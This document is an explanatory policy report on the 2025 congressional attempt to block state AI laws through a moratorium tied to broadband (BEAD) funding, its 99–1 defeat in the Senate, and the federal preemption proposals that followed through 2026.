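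Obernolte tried to keep the promise. In June 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which combined federal rules with a three-year preemption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft followed the usual form of preemption, in which federal rules replace state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI (the most capable models), but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall as written.

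In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, while mostly leaving states free to regulate how people use AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's Best*. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version.

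*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published by the newsletter Transformer on 4 December, compares the revised bill with two other serious proposals on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
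| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards |

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Rep. Sara Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The signatories of the 19 May letter had asked for the same arrangement of federal protections alongside state laws.

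This record supports Hall's doubts about Congress but doesn't prove them right. The moratorium never took effect, so nobody knows whether it would have hastened or delayed a federal law, and less time has passed than the ten years its supporters had asked for. Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The moratorium would probably have made much of those laws unenforceable, with no federal equivalent in place.

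Passing one of the three proposals would fill only part of the gap that CDT described, because all three deal with the most powerful models and the companies that build them. A tenant-screening score or a video-interview tool may rely on much simpler software, so the people CDT was most concerned about would still depend mainly on state laws and general federal ones. The SAFE AI Act would also take time to help, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a new Congress under Democratic control.

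## The Senate's broadband condition and the 99–1 vote

The House's moratorium was a direct ban, loosely attached to money for federal computer systems. Senator Ted Cruz, whose Commerce Committee wrote the Senate's version, needed a closer link to spending to satisfy the Byrd rule. He tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund for extending internet access. Stephanie Weiner attributed this link partly to the Senate's rules in *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* (2025). She had been chief counsel of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD.

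### Cruz's texts and the parliamentarian

Cruz's committee released its first text on 5 June. It offered $500 million through BEAD for AI infrastructure and put a ten-year moratorium into the law that governs the program. Fulton reported in *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* that the committee had replaced the House's moratorium with this arrangement. The Center for American Progress disagreed with such readings, arguing in *The Senate’s AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients* that the ban applied whether or not a state accepted broadband money.

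If that was right, the first text had much the same weakness as the House's, because a ban that applies even to states that take no money is hardly a condition of spending. The parliamentarian raised concerns, and Cruz then tied enforcement more explicitly to BEAD, according to the Center for American Progress. By 22 June the parliamentarian had advised that the provision could stay in the bill. The Consumer Federation of America protested that it "should have been stopped procedurally".

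On 25 June the committee published a revised text that renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause". The next day, Bloomberg reported that the parliamentarian had told Cruz it might break the rules after all and had advised him to rewrite it again. Cruz produced a new version on 27 June, and the parliamentarian allowed it. Two days later, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a further version.

| Text | Whom the moratorium bound | Length |
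|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Every state, on the Center for American Progress's reading | 10 years |
| 25 June | States that received new BEAD commitments, though senators disagreed about whether this reached the existing $42.45 billion | 10 years |
| 27 June | Much the same, in wording meant to limit the condition to the new $500 million | 10 years |
| 29 June | The same, with more exceptions and a new test for them | 5 years |

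### $500 million or $42.45 billion

The dispute over money turned on the word "obligated". The government obligates funds when it legally commits them to a recipient, which may be long before it pays them out. NTIA had already obligated the original BEAD money to the states, but it still held most of it. The Center for American Progress set out the relevant clauses of the 25 June text in *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025):

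- a state could not enforce its AI laws for ten years if NTIA obligated BEAD money to it on or after the date of enactment;
- nobody could obligate BEAD money for spending by a state, or by a company building networks for it, that was not complying with the moratorium;
- NTIA could "deobligate", or withdraw, a grant from a state that was not complying; and
- every state had to certify its compliance in its regular BEAD reports.

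Cruz said the moratorium was voluntary and would bind a state "if-and only if" it chose to take some of the new $500 million. Asked whether other states would keep their broadband money, his office replied that the government had already obligated all the old funds and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed the condition applied only to the new money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025).

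Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, believed the text had a "built in backdoor" to the whole fund. Her *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* used the example of Utah, which had an allocation of $317 million and a law requiring businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI. Even if Utah wanted none of the new money, Cantwell argued, it would have to certify compliance with the moratorium before it could commit funds to the companies that would build its networks, which no state had yet done. NTIA could withdraw the $317 million for non-compliance and then obligate it again. The moratorium would then apply, because the new obligation would come after enactment. If Utah refused the money on those terms, only states that accepted the moratorium could have it.

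The withdrawal is the weak point in this argument. The moratorium covered only states that received new obligations, so Utah could have replied that the rule did not apply to it. The text required compliance only "as applicable", which also supports that reply.

But Utah might have had to win that argument in court while its broadband projects waited. The Center for American Progress pointed out that NTIA could also withhold approval of a state's final broadband plan until the state agreed. NTIA already had other grounds for withdrawing grants, and any money it reissued would have carried the new condition. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, thought it "most likely", though not certain, that a court would apply the moratorium to all $42.45 billion.

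Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made Cruz's assurance harder to believe. On the day the text came out, Lutnick wrote that it would create "a single national standard for AI" and end "the chaos of 50 different state laws". A voluntary program could hardly have done that. Divided equally among 50 states, $500 million is $10 million each, about 3% of Utah's existing allocation. A large state that valued its AI laws would probably have declined the money. So either the condition also applied to existing funding, or the moratorium would have left many of the differing state laws in place.

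The 27 June rewrite narrowed the dispute but did not end it. The Center for American Progress said the rewrite dealt with nearly every problem the Center had raised about the old funds but left one ambiguous phrase about appropriations. Arnold and Bullock still considered their objections relevant on 30 June.

One of those objections was that companies, as well as NTIA, could probably have enforced the moratorium. The drafters wrote it as a prohibition on what states "may enforce" and didn't make the loss of a grant the only penalty. Courts have let private parties sue under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. A state that took the money might have faced lawsuits from AI companies whenever it tried to enforce an AI law, even if NTIA took no action. Arnold and Bullock thought this also violated the Byrd rule, because giving outsiders a right to sue is not a condition of a grant.

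### CDT's response to the broadband condition

CDT responded to the broadband version with a coalition letter and a statement by Eric Null, which it reprinted in its June newsletter. Null objected that states would have to choose between "accepting more funds to get communities online" and protecting residents from AI for ten years. He thought states should do both, and that the policy would be bad "even if the AI moratorium were narrowed".

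The phrase "more funds" makes Null's objection easier to defend than Cantwell's, since the objection holds even if Cruz was right that only the new money was at stake. But Null went too far in saying that AI companies in states that took the money would have "no accountability" under state or federal law. General federal laws and any state laws that the exceptions protected would still have applied to them.

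CDT signed the 25 June letter to Senate leaders, which had the same title as the 19 May letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, and repeated much of it. The signatories added that tying the moratorium to BEAD made it "worse rather than better" and called the arrangement "budgetary blackmail". They also wrote that "there is no version of this AI moratorium that makes it acceptable".

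That refusal ruled out the kind of bargain Cruz was about to offer, in which only a few popular laws would survive. But it did not mean that CDT opposed all preemption. After the vote, Null told StateScoop that "a good, substantive federal standard" might have left a role for overriding some state laws, if it had gone through a proper legislative process. He called it "completely unreasonable" to remove the state laws in return for a promise that Congress would act later. This position is more flexible than that of the 19 May signatories, who wanted both federal protections and state leadership.

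### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Blackburn's objections were closely tied to her state, Tennessee, whose ELVIS Act bars people from using AI to imitate a musician's voice without permission. The moratorium threatened that law. She was also a sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that would require technology companies to protect children from harmful material.

On 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years. They also listed kinds of law that could be exempt as generally applicable: those on unfair or deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and rights over a person's name, image or voice. Such a law would be exempt only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

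This test could have undone the exceptions. In *The AI Moratorium* (2025), published the same evening, Arnold and Bullock applied it to the ELVIS Act. Nearly all the cost of that law falls on AI companies, because it was meant to stop imitation by AI, so its burden on AI is arguably disproportionate. They argued that the test covered more than the last item in the list, the common law, because a comma preceded the test and because judge-made law that covers everyone is the least likely item to burden AI in particular. They concluded that the compromise would probably fail to protect the laws Blackburn wanted to save.

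Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that CDT warned the test might invite a flood of litigation and lead to a different kind of patchwork. The warning is plausible. Neither "undue" nor "disproportionate" has an obvious measure, so courts would have had to compare each law's burden on AI with its purpose. Two courts could easily have ruled differently on similar laws in neighbouring states, and a company would then have had to follow court rulings as well as statutes.

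R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the new wording, arguing that the list merely clarified an existing exemption for general laws. It did not read the burden test as undermining that exemption. It instead expected states to find "creative ways to contort" the exemption to pass AI rules under another name. Companies would have challenged those rules in court, so R Street's prediction supports CDT's warning about litigation. R Street didn't explain how a law like the ELVIS Act would pass the burden test.

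On 30 June a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025), many of them concerned with children's safety, urged senators to strike the provision. CDT did not sign, though several of the coalition's arguments were close to CDT's own. The coalition warned that "temporary" federal moratoriums can become permanent, as the one on internet access taxes did.

In CDT's own statement that day, Alexandra Reeve Givens said the repeated revisions made it clear that the drafters were "not considering the moratorium's full implications", and urged Congress to abandon it (Gross, 2025, *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill's 'vote-a-rama'*).

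### The vote

Blackburn abandoned the deal late on 30 June, less than a day after making it. She said the language was not acceptable to the people who most needed protection and could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She then joined Cantwell, the Democrat Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins on an amendment to remove the whole provision.

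According to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), the Senate reached the amendment at around 4:30 a.m. on 1 July, during a 27-hour session of votes on the budget bill. In her floor speech, Blackburn said that the Senate "has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology". She listed privacy and AI bills that Congress had failed to pass, and said the states had passed such laws.

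The Senate voted 99–1 for amendment 2814 on record vote 363, according to the official record reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had just announced that he would not seek re-election, cast the only vote against. Cruz voted to strike his own provision. He told the Senate that President Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", and blamed its failure partly on "outside interests".

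The Senate passed the rest of the bill 51–50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version on 3 July, and Trump signed it the next day.

Gross (2025) reports in *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill* that Reeve Givens said the vote reflected how unpopular unregulated AI was among voters and legislators of both parties. Reeve Givens called the vote a "resounding rebuke", and Null called it a "big victory".

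### Why the margin was so large

Not all of the 99 senators who voted to strike the moratorium opposed it. If every Democrat and allied independent voted to strike it, they needed four of the 53 Republicans to join them. Josh Hawley, Jerry Moran and Ron Johnson were already expected to do so. While Blackburn sided with Cruz, the opponents were one vote short unless Collins or another Republican joined them. Blackburn gave them enough votes when she changed sides. Other Republicans then had little to gain by voting for a provision that was going to lose, and Cruz's own vote to strike it suggests that many of the 99 were accepting defeat rather than rejecting the idea.

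Pressure from Republican-led states is a large part of why a handful of Republicans broke with their party. On 27 June, 17 Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove the moratorium from a bill the governors otherwise considered "very strong". Their request was hard to dismiss as partisan, and it came while Cruz was looking for votes.

Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, had called the moratorium "irresponsible". On 18 June, Blackburn and Cantwell held a joint online discussion with the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Blackburn was therefore hearing objections from her own state's attorney general well before the deal.

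Opposition in the House gave Republican leaders another reason to drop the moratorium. The House had passed its bill by a single vote in May. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, later said she would not support a final bill containing the moratorium.

The role of advocacy groups is harder to measure. Opponents ranged from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the Center for American Progress. In the Senate Commerce Committee's June press release, *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), Cantwell's office listed several dozen opponents, including CDT, along with Aboulafia and Hall's article. These groups found faults in each new text within days, sometimes hours, which made it difficult for Cruz to present a revision as a solution.

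Blackburn's floor speech resembled CDT's main objection, that Congress was blocking state laws without having passed its own. Many other groups made the same argument, so the similarity doesn't show that CDT persuaded her. The laws she most wanted to protect were not CDT's priorities. Later that summer, CDT announced that it had joined a court brief against a Mississippi law requiring age checks on social media, arguing that the law violated the free speech rights of adults and minors.

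### Later attempts at preemption

After the vote, Null predicted that "we will see this language again", according to StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement*. Brett Guthrie, who had introduced the moratorium in the House, promised to keep working for preemption, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Travis Hall called the result "ultimately a battle deferred" in CDT's August newsletter, *CDT Marks the ADA's 35th Anniversary* (2025).

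The White House took up the issue within weeks in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. Samir Jain, CDT's vice president of policy, said the plan contained "actively detrimental provisions", such as those hindering states' efforts to document and reduce harm from AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025).

In November, the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. More than 290 state lawmakers objected, according to MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. CDT and more than 250 other groups signed Demand Progress' letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). The signatories reused most of the June letter, complained of "yet another egregious attempt" to slip preemption into a larger bill, and cited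 a Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI and data security. Congress left preemption out of the defence bill.

Trump then acted without Congress. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025), he signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 to counter state AI laws through lawsuits and by making federal grants conditional on compliance. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration had to work indirectly. The grant conditions resembled Cruz's broadband plan.

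The lawsuits first affected the Colorado law that CDT had cited as a leading example of what the moratorium would block. In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to stop the law, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed that same day to pause enforcement, and a court blocked enforcement three days later. By June, state lawmakers had advanced a bill to replace the law with a narrower one, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise legal group.

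That month, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft Great American AI Act brought preemption back to Congress with a three-year override of state laws. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) described state leaders as "once again on edge". Another coalition letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), acknowledged that parts of the draft were worthwhile, including its transparency rules for the largest developers. The signatories still wanted Congress to reject the draft because they regarded the ban on state regulation as "the heart of this proposal" and the rest as "wrapping".

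Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Both 2026 drafts paired preemption with federal rules, which brought them closer to the bargain Null had said he might consider, though he had also asked for a strong standard and a proper process. The technology industry was still campaigning for a single national rulebook in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), while Congress considered a federal minimum that states could exceed.
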